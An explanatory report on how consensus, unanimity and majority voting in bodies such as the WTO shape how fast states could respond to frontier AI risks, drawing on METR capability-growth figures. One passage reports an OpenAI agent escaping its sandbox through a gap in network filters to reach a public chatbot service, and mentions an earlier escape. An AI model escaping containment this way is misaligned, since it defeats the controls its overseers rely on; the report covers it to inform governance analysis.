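# Consensus decision rules and the speed of multilateral responses to frontier AI risks

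## Decision rules, and what fast enough means for frontier AI

A multilateral body, such as the World Trade Organization or the UN climate conferences, is an organisation or standing conference in which several states negotiate common rules. Most of these bodies decide by consensus, meaning they adopt a decision without a vote if no member present formally objects. One state can therefore block a decision, or refuse to accept it until the others have weakened it.

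Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, mostly American or Chinese, develop them, but the risks cross borders. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes about cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of control over a model in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay on slowing the field down. Any international rules on such risks would have to come from a body of states with some way of making decisions, and the models change within months. It is not obvious that consensus is the problem, because a decision rule governs only part of the process of turning concern about a danger into a working rule.

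### How a group of states can decide

Consensus resembles the way a group of friends picks a restaurant. Somebody names a place, and they go if nobody objects, even though one or two may have preferred something else.

Unanimity is stricter than consensus. A body that requires it adopts a decision only if every member votes in favour, much as four siblings who have inherited a house can sell it only when all four have signed. A sibling who does not answer letters holds up the sale, whereas under consensus an absent member cannot block a decision. People often use the two words interchangeably, but diplomats have reason to distinguish them, because a government that dislikes a text and does not want the blame for blocking it can let it pass under consensus by keeping quiet. Under unanimity, its silence would block the text.

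A qualified majority is a set share of the votes above one half, such as two thirds or three quarters. The owners in a block of flats may need three quarters of the votes to replace the roof, and those who voted against still pay their share. Some international bodies require the support of both a set share of the states and states representing a set share of the combined population.

A fallback vote combines the two approaches by letting members vote only after efforts to reach consensus have failed. English criminal trials use a similar rule. The judge first asks the jury for a unanimous verdict, and may accept a ten-to-two verdict only after the jurors have deliberated for more than two hours without agreeing.

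Other rules deal with members who dislike a decision that the body has already taken. An opt-out binds every member except those that object within a set period. British employers enrol most new staff in a pension on these terms, and anyone who does not want it has a month to leave. Under tacit acceptance, an amendment enters into force for all members on a set date unless enough states object beforehand. For example, a residents' association might announce that new parking rules will start on 1 June unless a third of the households object in writing. If only a few object, the rules still take effect, though some treaties that work this way also let the objectors stay out.

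Finally, members can authorise an official or a technical body to decide for them, which is called a delegated decision. For example, a town gives a lifeguard the power to close the water without a vote.

A single agreement can use several of these rules. States might adopt a treaty by consensus, amend its annexes by tacit acceptance and leave urgent measures to an official. Calling something "a consensus body" therefore describes only one step in its work.

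### The five stages of response time

Response time here means the time from the recognition of a hazard to the day a rule addressing it enters into force. It covers the first four stages below. The fifth stage begins once a rule exists and determines how long the next response will take.

1. Recognising the hazard. Scientists, inspectors or companies usually do this, and states take no vote on it. Where governments have reserved the right to approve the experts' findings, however, consensus can slow even this stage.
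2. Setting the agenda. Members normally adopt a meeting's agenda under the rule they use for other decisions. In a consensus body, one state can keep a subject off the table before anyone has drafted a text.
3. Adoption. The members settle the text by consensus, unanimity, qualified majority or a fallback vote. This is the stage people generally have in mind when they talk about a body's decision rule.
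4. Entry into force. An adopted treaty does not yet bind anyone. It ordinarily waits for ratification, a state's formal consent to be bound, which usually follows approval at home, and the treaty sets how many ratifications it needs. Tacit acceptance puts a fixed date in place of that wait, and an opt-out puts a period for objections there.
5. Later updating. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment has to go through adoption and ratification all over again. States can spare themselves this if they agreed at the outset to change technical parts by qualified majority, tacit acceptance or delegated decision.

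Changing from consensus to voting may therefore save less time than its supporters expect. If a treaty needs two years of negotiation and three years of ratification, halving the negotiation shortens the whole process only from five years to four. Voting can also change what the text contains and who joins, and theories of voting rules try to predict these effects. But ratification can affect speed more than the voting rule does, and when the subject keeps changing, the procedure for updating the treaty can matter more than either.

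### How quickly frontier AI changes

The most widely used measure of the pace of frontier AI is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts.

To measure a model's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. The AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and the time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model works alone. Models typically finish the tasks they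 can do several times faster than people.

In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *t*/3.6 during a decision that takes *t* months.

| Delay | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
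| 11 days | 0.1 | 1.07 times |
| 60 days | 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 90 days | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 24 months | 6.7 | 100 times |

Suppose that when negotiations begin, the best models can complete tasks that take a person one eight-hour working day. If the trend holds, a year later they will complete tasks that take 80 hours, or two working weeks. After two years, they will complete tasks that take 800 hours, or nearly five months of work.

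*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size in the 3.6-month doubling time would put growth over 12 months between 8-fold and 13-fold. The reanalysis could not correct for the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to stronger human testers, which could bias the doubling time.

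The period over which growth is measured matters more. In January 2026, one of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), put the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months, but noted that horizons had grown about sixfold in the previous nine months, equivalent to a doubling about every three and a half months. Even at the slower long-run pace, horizons would multiply by three to four during a 12-month delay and by 11 to 16 during a 24-month delay.

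The formula becomes meaningless over long enough periods. A ten-year negotiation would mean 33 doublings, or growth of about ten billion times. The METR author calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because the test tasks are self-contained and most human work of that length involves other people.

### Why capability is only a rough proxy for hazard

A time horizon measures performance on a set of tests. The Star pointed out in *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) that METR's chart does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover. It does not measure the likelihood of a cyberattack or an epidemic either.

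Even as a measure of capability, the time horizon is uneven. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. For the November update, METR also tested work that calls for judgment by having models design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and concluded that the jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

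Ramez Naam (2026) raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If Naam is right, AI is changing real work more slowly than the table above suggests, and negotiators have somewhat more time.

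But hazard can also rise faster than such measures do. An employer may need a model to succeed 98% of the time before handing over a task, while an attacker who can easily try again may accept a much lower success rate. Hazard can also fall while capability rises. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' safeguards, how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

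The doubling time is therefore most useful for estimating how soon a rule's assumptions about AI will go out of date, and is a poor guide to how fast the danger grows.

### How much time different AI decisions allow

Some decisions about frontier AI have to come within hours, and others can reasonably take years. The time available depends largely on whether the task is to stop an incident, revise a threshold or test, or create a regime.

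Responders have hours to days to stop an incident. On September 20, 2026, an AI agent at OpenAI (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) escaped its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. The agent found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot service. The Chinese business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it 3 minutes later. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, from September 20 to October 1, a period covered in its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It announced the pause, its second in about three months, on September 25. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after an earlier escape had proved insufficient.

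The time horizon grows by only about 7% over 11 days, so the doubling time matters little in a case like this. The limiting factor is how much a running model can do before somebody stops it. No conference of states can act within minutes or hours, whatever its voting rule, because delegations have to travel or connect and then wait for instructions from their capitals. OpenAI could act because one management controlled the computers. The only comparable arrangement for states is to delegate the decision, by agreeing beforehand who may order a halt and on what grounds.

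The time available for revising a threshold or a test is weeks to months. A threshold might be a score on a hacking test above which a developer has to add safeguards. One yardstick is Amodei's November 2026 proposal, which recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models speed up the development of their own successors. Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and has separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

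If such a wait became law, regulators would have that time to examine a new model and change the rules for it. Testing would take up part of the wait, since METR needs at least one to two weeks for a single time-horizon evaluation. After two weeks of testing, a 14-day wait would leave no time for a decision, a 60-day wait would leave about six and a half weeks, and a 90-day wait would leave about eleven. If a body meets once a year, four to six consecutive waits of 60 to 90 days would pass between meetings.

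This report uses these numbers to judge decision speed, not as a safe pace for AI. They come from the head of a company that the rules would bind, and critics consider them far too low. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the wait to a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Amodei had earlier hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants developers to stop altogether, dismisses the 14-day offer as inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

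Creating a regime, meaning a treaty or institution with its own members, duties and procedures, usually takes years. Three years of negotiation and ratification would span ten doublings, or growth of about a thousand times. States can wait that long only if an interim arrangement covers the hazard and the treaty leaves its technical details open to quick revision. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. He also observes that four years ago AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the software at the leading AI companies. If negotiators had begun a treaty at the start of those four years and written tests for the models of the day into its main text, hardly anyone might still have been using those models by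 the end.

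## How a voting rule affects the speed and content of decisions

When a voting rule requires more members to agree, decisions are harder to reach, but each member is better protected from decisions it would strongly oppose. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, used this trade-off as a basis for choosing a rule. They wrote about citizens and their governments, but scholars of international organisations reason about states in much the same way.

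External costs here are the losses a member expects from decisions that others take against its interests. Suppose any resident of a town could order repairs to their own street at public expense. Residents would order far too many repairs because their neighbours would pay most of the bill. External costs fall as more members have to agree, and they reach zero under unanimity because each member can then block any decision that would harm it.

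Decision-making costs are the time and effort members spend reaching agreement. They rise with the number of members who must agree, slowly at first and then faster. When a proposal needs only some members' support, the others can replace a member who demands too much. Close to unanimity they have no one to replace that member with, so each member can gain by holding out for a better deal. Buchanan and Tullock thought these costs might approach infinity in a large group if they include the good bargains that members never strike.

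The best voting rule requires agreement from the number of members, *n*, that minimizes C(*n*) + D(*n*), where C(*n*) is the external costs and D(*n*) is the decision-making costs. That number depends on the subject, so people may reasonably insist on something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away their property but accept a much smaller majority for fire safety or mosquito control. The next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, adds that a rational person would always choose unanimity if decision-making costs were negligible.

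Waiting has a further disadvantage with frontier AI, because the models improve while states negotiate. This is a reason to require fewer states to agree, although a state that expects to be outvoted may still prefer to wait.

### What different rules allow to pass

In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal described what he called the law of the least ambitious programme, under which states can do no more together than the least enthusiastic of them will accept. According to *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006), the law assumes that a decision needs the consent of every state it is meant to cover, that governments weigh the consequences rationally, and that each cares only about its own gains.

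In a hypothetical example, seven states are negotiating how strict a new rule should be. Their preferred levels are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. No rule exists yet, so the status quo is 0. Each state accepts any proposal at least as close to its preferred level as 0 is. The state that prefers 3, for instance, accepts anything up to 6, because 6 and 0 are equally far from 3.

| Votes needed | Strictest proposal that can pass | Preferred levels of the states against it |
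|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 2 | None |
| 6 of 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 of 7 | 6 | 1, 2 |
| 4 of 7 | 10 | 1, 2, 3 |

A simple majority can therefore adopt a rule five times as strict as unanimity allows. Whether it adopts one that strict depends on who drafts the proposal, since the same four states would also vote for a rule of 5. A rule of 10 would impose external costs on the state that prefers 1, which would be nine levels from what it wants instead of the one level it is with no rule.

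States can also reach a stricter agreement by leaving out a reluctant government. If the state that prefers 1 stays outside, the other six can unanimously adopt a 4. If the state that prefers 2 also stays out, the remaining five can adopt a 6, which is as strict as a five-of-seven vote allows, but the two outsiders are not bound by it. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, entered into force without the United States. Underdal later narrowed the law to states whose participation is indispensable. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, recommended building climate agreements around only the most important countries. For frontier AI, leaving countries out could work only if they were not developing frontier models.

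The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for any actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Tsebelis (1995) argued that change becomes less likely as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as each becomes more united internally. The effect of adding a veto player depends on its position. If an eighth state that preferred 4 joined the seven, the strictest rule possible under unanimity would still be 2, but if the new state preferred 0.5, it would fall to 1.

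Now suppose the seven states have unanimously adopted a rule of 2 and want to revise it. The state that prefers 1 will reject anything stricter, and the states that prefer more than 2 will reject anything weaker, so the rule cannot change. This would remain true even if growing danger led every state to double its preferred level, because the most reluctant state would then want exactly 2.

Voting would help, but less than it would have at the start. With a 2 already in force, a five-of-seven vote can raise the rule only to 4. The state that prefers 3 would have accepted a 6 when the alternative was no rule, but it likes a 2 better than a 6. States that adopt a weak rule first, hoping to tighten it later, may therefore end up with a weaker rule than they could have had by waiting, though they would have had no protection while they waited.

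Vetoes can protect strict measures as well as weak ones. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the UN sanctions on Iraq, which any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed in 1990. Once the sanctions were in place, lifting them required nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so a single permanent member could keep them in force.

### How the number of states matters

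A large body that needs every state's acceptance may fail to agree even when nearly every state is willing. If each of *N* states independently accepts a proposal with probability *p*, the probability that all of them accept is *p* to the power of *N*. This is 81% for two states that are each 90% likely to accept, but only about 15% for 190 states that are each 99% likely to accept. Under the same assumption of independence, a two-thirds vote among 190 states would be practically certain to pass even if each state were only 90% likely to accept, because it would need just 127 votes.

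Governments, however, follow allies and regional groups rather than deciding independently. If the 190 states formed ten independent blocs, each with a 0.99 probability of accepting, all ten would accept about 90% of the time. Negotiators also redraft a text until the likely objectors can accept it.

In the original example with 190 states, only about two object on average, and the others can try to win them over by offering side payments (money or some other benefit in return for acceptance), linking the issue to another on which the objector wants something, or applying pressure. Hovi and Sprinz describe a case from the 1980s, when the European Community was negotiating limits on pollution from large power plants under a unanimity rule. The United Kingdom was the most reluctant member. The other governments compensated the countries that had sided with it, and the UK, by then isolated,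 gave way.

Underdal's law applies only when states consider each measure "only on its own merits", so it excludes deals in which a government receives something for dropping an objection. These deals remove an objection, but they take time to arrange and give the government a reason to object again. Assuming that states decide independently can therefore make agreement look too unlikely if the other states can isolate an objector, or too likely if they end up encouraging more objectors.

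### The case for consensus

A state that loses a vote can often ignore the result because no police force will make it comply. A majority may therefore adopt a strict rule without changing what the minority does. If every state has consented, each had at least some reason to accept the rule when it was adopted.

*Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli 2003, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006) makes this argument mathematically. In its model, a group of states repeatedly decides whether to act together, and the action works only if all of them take part. Each state knows how much it would gain, but nobody knows which future actions will be easy for it and which will be burdensome.

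In their example, two states each gain 1 from acting together, and acting costs each state either 0.5 or 1.2. If only one state is in favour, acting leaves it 0.5 better off and the other 0.2 worse off, a combined gain of 0.3. Before they know which side each will be on, both would therefore agree to act whenever at least one is in favour. When the time comes, however, the opponent can avoid its loss of 0.2 by not taking part.

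The opponent will comply only if future cooperation is worth more to it than what it would lose by complying. Suppose each state is equally likely to face the low or the high cost in each decision, and a state that breaks its word loses all future cooperation. The arrangement is then worth an average of 0.2 per decision to each state, so the opponent will comply if it gives each decision at least half the weight of the one before. If it gives future decisions less weight than this, the only workable rule is unanimity, under which no state has to act against its own interests.

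Maggi and Morelli found that this all-or-nothing result holds more generally. The best majority rule can work if states care enough about the future, but otherwise only unanimity works, and a stricter majority rule will not help. They expected majority voting in bodies whose governments are stable, have similar interests and often take decisions together. Payments to the losing side make majority voting easier to sustain. Where states care moderately about the future, the best arrangement is unanimity for high-stakes decisions and a majority for low-stakes ones.

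For frontier AI, the weakest assumption here is that states do not know which side they will be on. The United States and China can already see that restrictions on developers would fall mainly on them. Maggi and Morelli did not solve the model for unequal states, but they suspected that the best rule would sometimes give a veto only to the powerful ones. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (2020) analyses a related model and similarly concludes that the best arrangement gives states different voting weights, which in some cases resemble the distribution of voting power at the UN.

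A veto can also persuade an important state to join an organisation. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) reports that Australia was the only developed country among the founders of an international association of bauxite producers and did not want the others to be able to outvote it. They agreed to unanimity to secure its membership. Weighted voting, in which some members have more votes than others, can serve the same purpose. Changes to the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) need 85% of the votes, and only the United States has enough to block them alone, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note that draws partly on conversations with language models.

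Forethought also summarises work by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, who applied the trade-off between decision costs and what they call exploitation costs to states. They expect states with similar interests to accept decisions by smaller majorities, because losing a vote harms them less. By this reasoning, a group of like-minded allies could agree to majority voting on AI more easily than a group that included both the United States and China.

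Consensus appeals to weak states because it gives a small delegation the same formal right to object as a large one. In practice, it protects them less than that right implies. Richard Steinberg, another legal scholar, argued in 2002 that powerful states had dominated trade negotiations conducted by consensus because they could shape the agenda and threaten to take their markets elsewhere. No vote recorded this imbalance, and some governments may like the lack of a record. Gould (2016) suggests that democratic governments value the opacity of consensus because it lets them bargain in secret.

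### What comparisons across many organisations have found

Blake and Payton collected the founding voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations set up between 1944 and 2005, 80% of those that met their criteria. For each, they recorded how the highest decision-making body takes ordinary decisions of substance. They found majority voting in 44%, unanimity in 35% and weighted voting in 18%. The rest had not yet specified a rule.

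They then estimated how the type of organisation affected the choice of voting rule, holding other characteristics fixed. A focus on security raised the probability of unanimity by 48 percentage points, and being a bank or fund raised the probability of weighted voting by 76 points. The chance of choosing unanimity fell with size, from roughly even with about five founding members to about a quarter with 15 and close to zero with more than 40. A worldwide treaty on frontier AI would be a security agreement, which makes unanimity more likely, but also a very large one, which makes it less likely.

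The level of democracy among the founders made no clear difference. More recently, Tallberg and Vikberg's *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations* (2025) found a link between design and the mix of democracies and autocracies, but only in general-purpose organisations, which would not include a body that dealt only with AI.

Blake and Payton's figures cover formal rules, which can differ considerably from practice, and have no separate category for consensus. Payton (2010) noted that almost all international organisations have official voting rules, yet many often decide by consensus. In the environmental data that Hovi and Sprinz reproduce, unanimity and consensus made up 47% of the decision rules in the treaties and 79% of those in actual use, while qualified majority made up 22% of the rules in the treaties and 8% of those in use.

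A voting rule can affect the outcome even when no vote is held. Blake and Payton point out that consensus on the IMF's board indicates that directors with enough votes to pass a decision support it. Opponents know they would lose, so they often see little point in forcing a vote. A body that can fall back on a vote may therefore behave differently from one that can't, even if it never holds one.

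The broadest test of whether voting rules affect output is *Decision-making in international organizations*, by Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021). They counted the decisions made by the main bodies of 30 organisations, half global and half regional, from 1980 to 2011. Because the European Union adopts hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen, they compared each organisation with its own past. One index compares a year's output with the previous three years, and the other with the average of all earlier years. They also scored how far each organisation had replaced national vetoes with majority voting, on a scale from 0 to 1.

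More majority voting was associated with higher output on the long-term index. An increase in the majority-voting score from 0.12 to 0.37, which separates the lowest quarter of cases from the highest, was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the output index. For comparison, the EU's output index rose by 0.04, or about 120 decisions, between 2010 and 2011, after the Lisbon Treaty had extended majority voting.

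The study found that extending majority voting had no clear overall effect in the short term. Organisations that already voted a good deal adopted more decisions soon after the change, but those that had relied on consensus tended to adopt fewer. One example is the Arab Maghreb Union, which extended majority voting in 1991. If this pattern is real, a consensus body that switched to voting in the middle of a crisis might at first adopt fewer decisions.

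These results do not settle whether voting is faster. Sommerer and colleagues counted decisions but did not measure how long each one took. A minor resolution could count as much as a major treaty, and a body could adopt more decisions because weak ones had become easier to pass. The long-term effect held up in most of their checks, but it was no longer statistically significant when they left out the adjustments for events in particular years or for lasting differences between organisations. Some studies have timed individual EU laws, but few other organisations resemble the EU.

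Other research puts less weight on formal rules. *Beyond institutional design* (Lall 2017) argues that the main obstacle to good performance is that states use international organisations to pursue narrow national interests. A different voting rule would not remove those interests, although it might make it harder for one state to impose its own on the others. In a survey that Forethought summarises, people who work at international organisations rated organisations with consensus rules as worse at solving problems. But these ratings are impressions, and organisations may choose consensus because their problems are hard.

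Sommerer and colleagues expected organisations to adopt more decisions when states delegated more authority to independent officials or courts, but found that they generally adopted fewer. The drop was linked to authority over setting the agenda and settling disputes, while authority over final decisions made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that governments spend time and effort monitoring the officials they have empowered. The study counts only decisions by the main body of states, so it would omit an official's order to stop a dangerous activity, however quickly it was issued.

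Experts surveyed more recently took a more favourable view of independent officials. For *The Effect of Institutional Design on IOs’ Ability to Deal with Challenges*, Verhaegen, Dijkstra and Sommerer surveyed 763 experts in August and September 2025. The experts compared pairs of fictional organisations and judged which was more likely to survive and carry out its mandate under gridlock, the withdrawal of members or a shortage of resources. They thought that policy initiatives by an organisation's own leaders would help most against gridlock. These results need not conflict with those of the earlier study, which Sommerer also worked on. The survey covered how an organisation might get out of a deadlock, not how many decisions it adopts in an ordinary year, and it recorded what experts expected rather than what organisations had done.

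## The World Trade Organization: consensus and the agreements made around it

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the main global trade rules and has 166 members. Its founding treaty lets them vote when consensus fails, but they almost never do. Trade ministers from every member meet at least once every two years as the Ministerial Conference, the WTO's highest body. Between those meetings, diplomats in Geneva act for them in the General Council.

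### What the treaty allows

Article IX of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* provides for a vote when members cannot reach consensus. Each member has one vote, and a majority of the votes cast is normally enough. However, admitting a new member requires two thirds of the members, and adopting a binding interpretation of the rules or releasing a member from an obligation requires three quarters.

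WTO members have voted only a handful of times in 30 years, according to *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025), by a former chair of the WTO's appeals court. One of those votes admitted Ecuador in the mid-1990s. Observers at the time expected governments to object only when a vital national interest was at stake, as they had under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. Under the WTO treaty, however, an objection counts whatever the reason for it.

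Voting would also achieve less than one might expect from Article IX. An amendment that changes members' rights and obligations takes effect once two thirds of them accept it, but it binds only those that have accepted it. A majority therefore cannot simply impose a new duty on India or the United States. Three quarters of the members could require a holdout to accept an amendment or risk losing its membership, but they have never done so.

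Some decisions have no fallback vote. A plurilateral agreement binds only the members that join it. Annex 4 of the treaty lists those that the WTO recognises as part of its law, and under Article X:9 members can add to that list "exclusively by consensus". A footnote to Article IX also excludes dispute settlement from the fallback vote.

Changing these rules is harder still, because an amendment to Article IX or Article X takes effect only when every member has accepted it (Naidu, 2026, *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*). A government can therefore keep its veto over new plurilateral agreements by never accepting the amendment that would remove it.

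### Package bargaining and the Doha Round

Trade negotiators often combine many subjects into one package, on the understanding that nothing is agreed until everything is. Suppose a cut in farm subsidies would leave country A better off by 3 and country B worse off by 1, while a cut in industrial tariffs would do the reverse. If the measures were considered separately under consensus, B would block the first and A the second. If they adopt both, each gains 2. But a dispute over one subject can hold up others on which everyone already agrees.

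The Doha Round was a package of this kind, covering agriculture, industrial tariffs, services, fishing subsidies and several other subjects.

- **November 2001:** Ministers launch the round in Doha and aim to finish by January 2005.
- **September 2003:** A ministerial conference in Cancún breaks down.
- **July 2006:** The WTO's Director-General suspends the talks.
- **July 2008:** Ministers come close to a deal in Geneva. It fails mainly because India and the United States cannot agree on how far poorer countries may raise tariffs to protect farmers from a surge of imports.
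- **December 2013:** In Bali, ministers take customs procedures out of the package and conclude a separate Trade Facilitation Agreement.
- **December 2015:** In Nairobi, ministers record that they disagree about whether to continue the round. They have never formally ended it.

India linked even the customs agreement to a separate issue. In July 2014, it refused to let members adopt the legal instrument that would bring the agreement into force until they gave firmer protection to India's public food stocks. Members and India settled the dispute that November, and the agreement took effect in February 2017.

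The fisheries agreement took longer. The Doha ministers instructed negotiators to tighten the rules on government subsidies that help fishing fleets catch more than fish stocks can replace, and members adopted an agreement more than 20 years later, in June 2022. It bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks and for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional body regulates. It does not cover the broader subsidies that allow fleets to grow too large, because members could not agree on them. If members do not adopt rules on these subsidies within four years of the agreement's entry into force, the whole agreement lapses unless the General Council decides otherwise.

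| Agreement | Mandate or start of talks | Text agreed | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisheries subsidies | November 2001 | June 2022 | September 2025 | 23 years 10 months |
| Medicines amendment | November 2001 | December 2005 | January 2017 | 15 years 2 months |
| Trade facilitation | July 2004 | December 2013 | February 2017 | 12 years 7 months |

Ratification of the fisheries agreement by two thirds of the members took only about three years of the total. India accepted the agreement on July 20, 2026 (Odisha Diary, *India Becomes a Party to the WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies*, 2026), ten months after it had entered into force for others.

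Most of the delay to the medicines amendment, which helps countries without drug factories import cheap generic medicines, came after adoption. Members agreed on it in four years and then took 11 years to ratify it. Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023) noted that Côte d'Ivoire was applying the amended rules while neighbouring Ghana was still under the old ones. The delay did less harm than it might have because in August 2003, less than two years after the Doha meeting, members had adopted a temporary waiver with much the same effect. The waiver is the closest of all these measures to a fast response, and members adopted it by consensus.

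### Reverse consensus and the missing judges

Under the GATT, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling because adopting it required consensus among all members, including the loser. The WTO's founders replaced this rule with reverse consensus, under which a ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to block it.

When a government complains that another has broken WTO rules, the two first hold consultations. If these fail, the complainant can ask for a panel, usually of three experts. All members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, set up the panel unless they decide by consensus not to, and they adopt its ruling on the same terms. Stopping a ruling would therefore require the agreement of the government that won, which has good reason to refuse.

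Reverse consensus covers only some steps, however. The Dispute Settlement Body still adopts its agenda by ordinary consensus. Van den Bossche describes how the United States used this rule to keep Venezuela from getting a panel on US trade restrictions. The United States objected to the agenda, so the meeting could not take place and the automatic decision on the panel never came up.

Appointing judges also requires ordinary consensus. Either side can appeal a panel's ruling to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven members who serve four-year terms. Three of them hear each appeal.

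- **May 2016:** The Obama administration blocks the reappointment of one judge.
- **2017:** The Trump administration begins to block all appointments.
- **December 2019:** The terms of two of the last three judges end, leaving too few to hear a new appeal.
- **November 2020:** The last judge's term ends.
- **April 2025:** Colombia, on behalf of 130 members, proposes for the 86th time that the appointment process begin. The United States objects again.

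American officials complained that the judges exceeded their powers, treated their own past rulings as binding and missed deadlines. The Biden administration kept the block in place, and it has lasted through several changes of government.

Members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can keep the case open indefinitely by appealing to a court that has no judges. Lawyers call this "appealing into the void". It gives the loser back the veto that reverse consensus had removed, although nobody has changed the rule. The founders could have prevented this with a rule that kept judges in office until members appointed their successors. An AI agreement that borrowed reverse consensus would need similar protection for its inspectors or judges.

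Van den Bossche suggests that members consider voting when a government abuses consensus to block procedural decisions, and he counts the appointment of judges as a procedural decision. The legality of such a vote is doubtful because of the footnote that places dispute settlement decisions under a separate text, which requires consensus. If members did appoint judges over the United States' objection, it could refuse to comply with their rulings.

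In April 2020, less than five months after the Appellate Body lost its quorum, the EU, China and other WTO members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Participants agree to take appeals to three arbitrators drawn from a standing pool and to accept the award as final. They did not need anyone else's consent because the WTO's dispute rules already allow two governments to choose arbitration. By March 2026 the arrangement had 61 participants, accounting for roughly 60% of world trade (Junio 2026, *MC14 in Yaoundé*). It covers only disputes between participants, which do not include the United States.

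### Smaller agreements on investment and digital trade

Some governments responded to the failure of the Doha Round by negotiating new subjects in smaller groups. According to the Lowy Institute, 70 countries began work on investment facilitation in December 2017. Their agreement would simplify the permits and procedures that foreign investors face, without opening any new sector to them. The parties finished it in February 2024 and asked the Ministerial Conference in Abu Dhabi to add it to Annex 4, but India objected. India objected again at several General Council meetings, and South Africa and Türkiye joined it at some of them.

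Another group began negotiating rules on electronic commerce in January 2019 and settled a text in July 2024. The same three countries and a few others blocked its addition to Annex 4 in February 2025.

Only willing members joined these groups, yet each group took five to six years to agree on a text. That is much faster than the fisheries talks, but it suggests that leaving out reluctant members does not shorten negotiations to months.

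Participants do not always need Annex 4. One group wrote its rules on licensing service providers into each participant's own list of WTO commitments. Kazakhstan did so in October 2026, according to the WTO's *Services domestic regulation disciplines enter into force for Kazakhstan* (2026). This approach suits promises a country can make on its own, such as publishing its licensing criteria, better than it would suit an agreement with its own committee and dispute procedures.

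### The Yaoundé conference

Ministers faced all these disputes at the 14th Ministerial Conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from March 26 to 30, 2026. They hoped to agree on a short statement and a work plan for reforming the WTO, including how it makes decisions, but left without an overall declaration or a work plan.

The first failure concerned the moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software and streamed films. Members had agreed to it in 1998 and renewed it at one conference after another, but this time it expired. The United States Studies Centre (2026) reports that Washington wanted a permanent extension and Brazil a four-year one. Spisak (2026), in *WTO reform after Yaoundé*, names Türkiye as well as Brazil among those blocking a longer extension.

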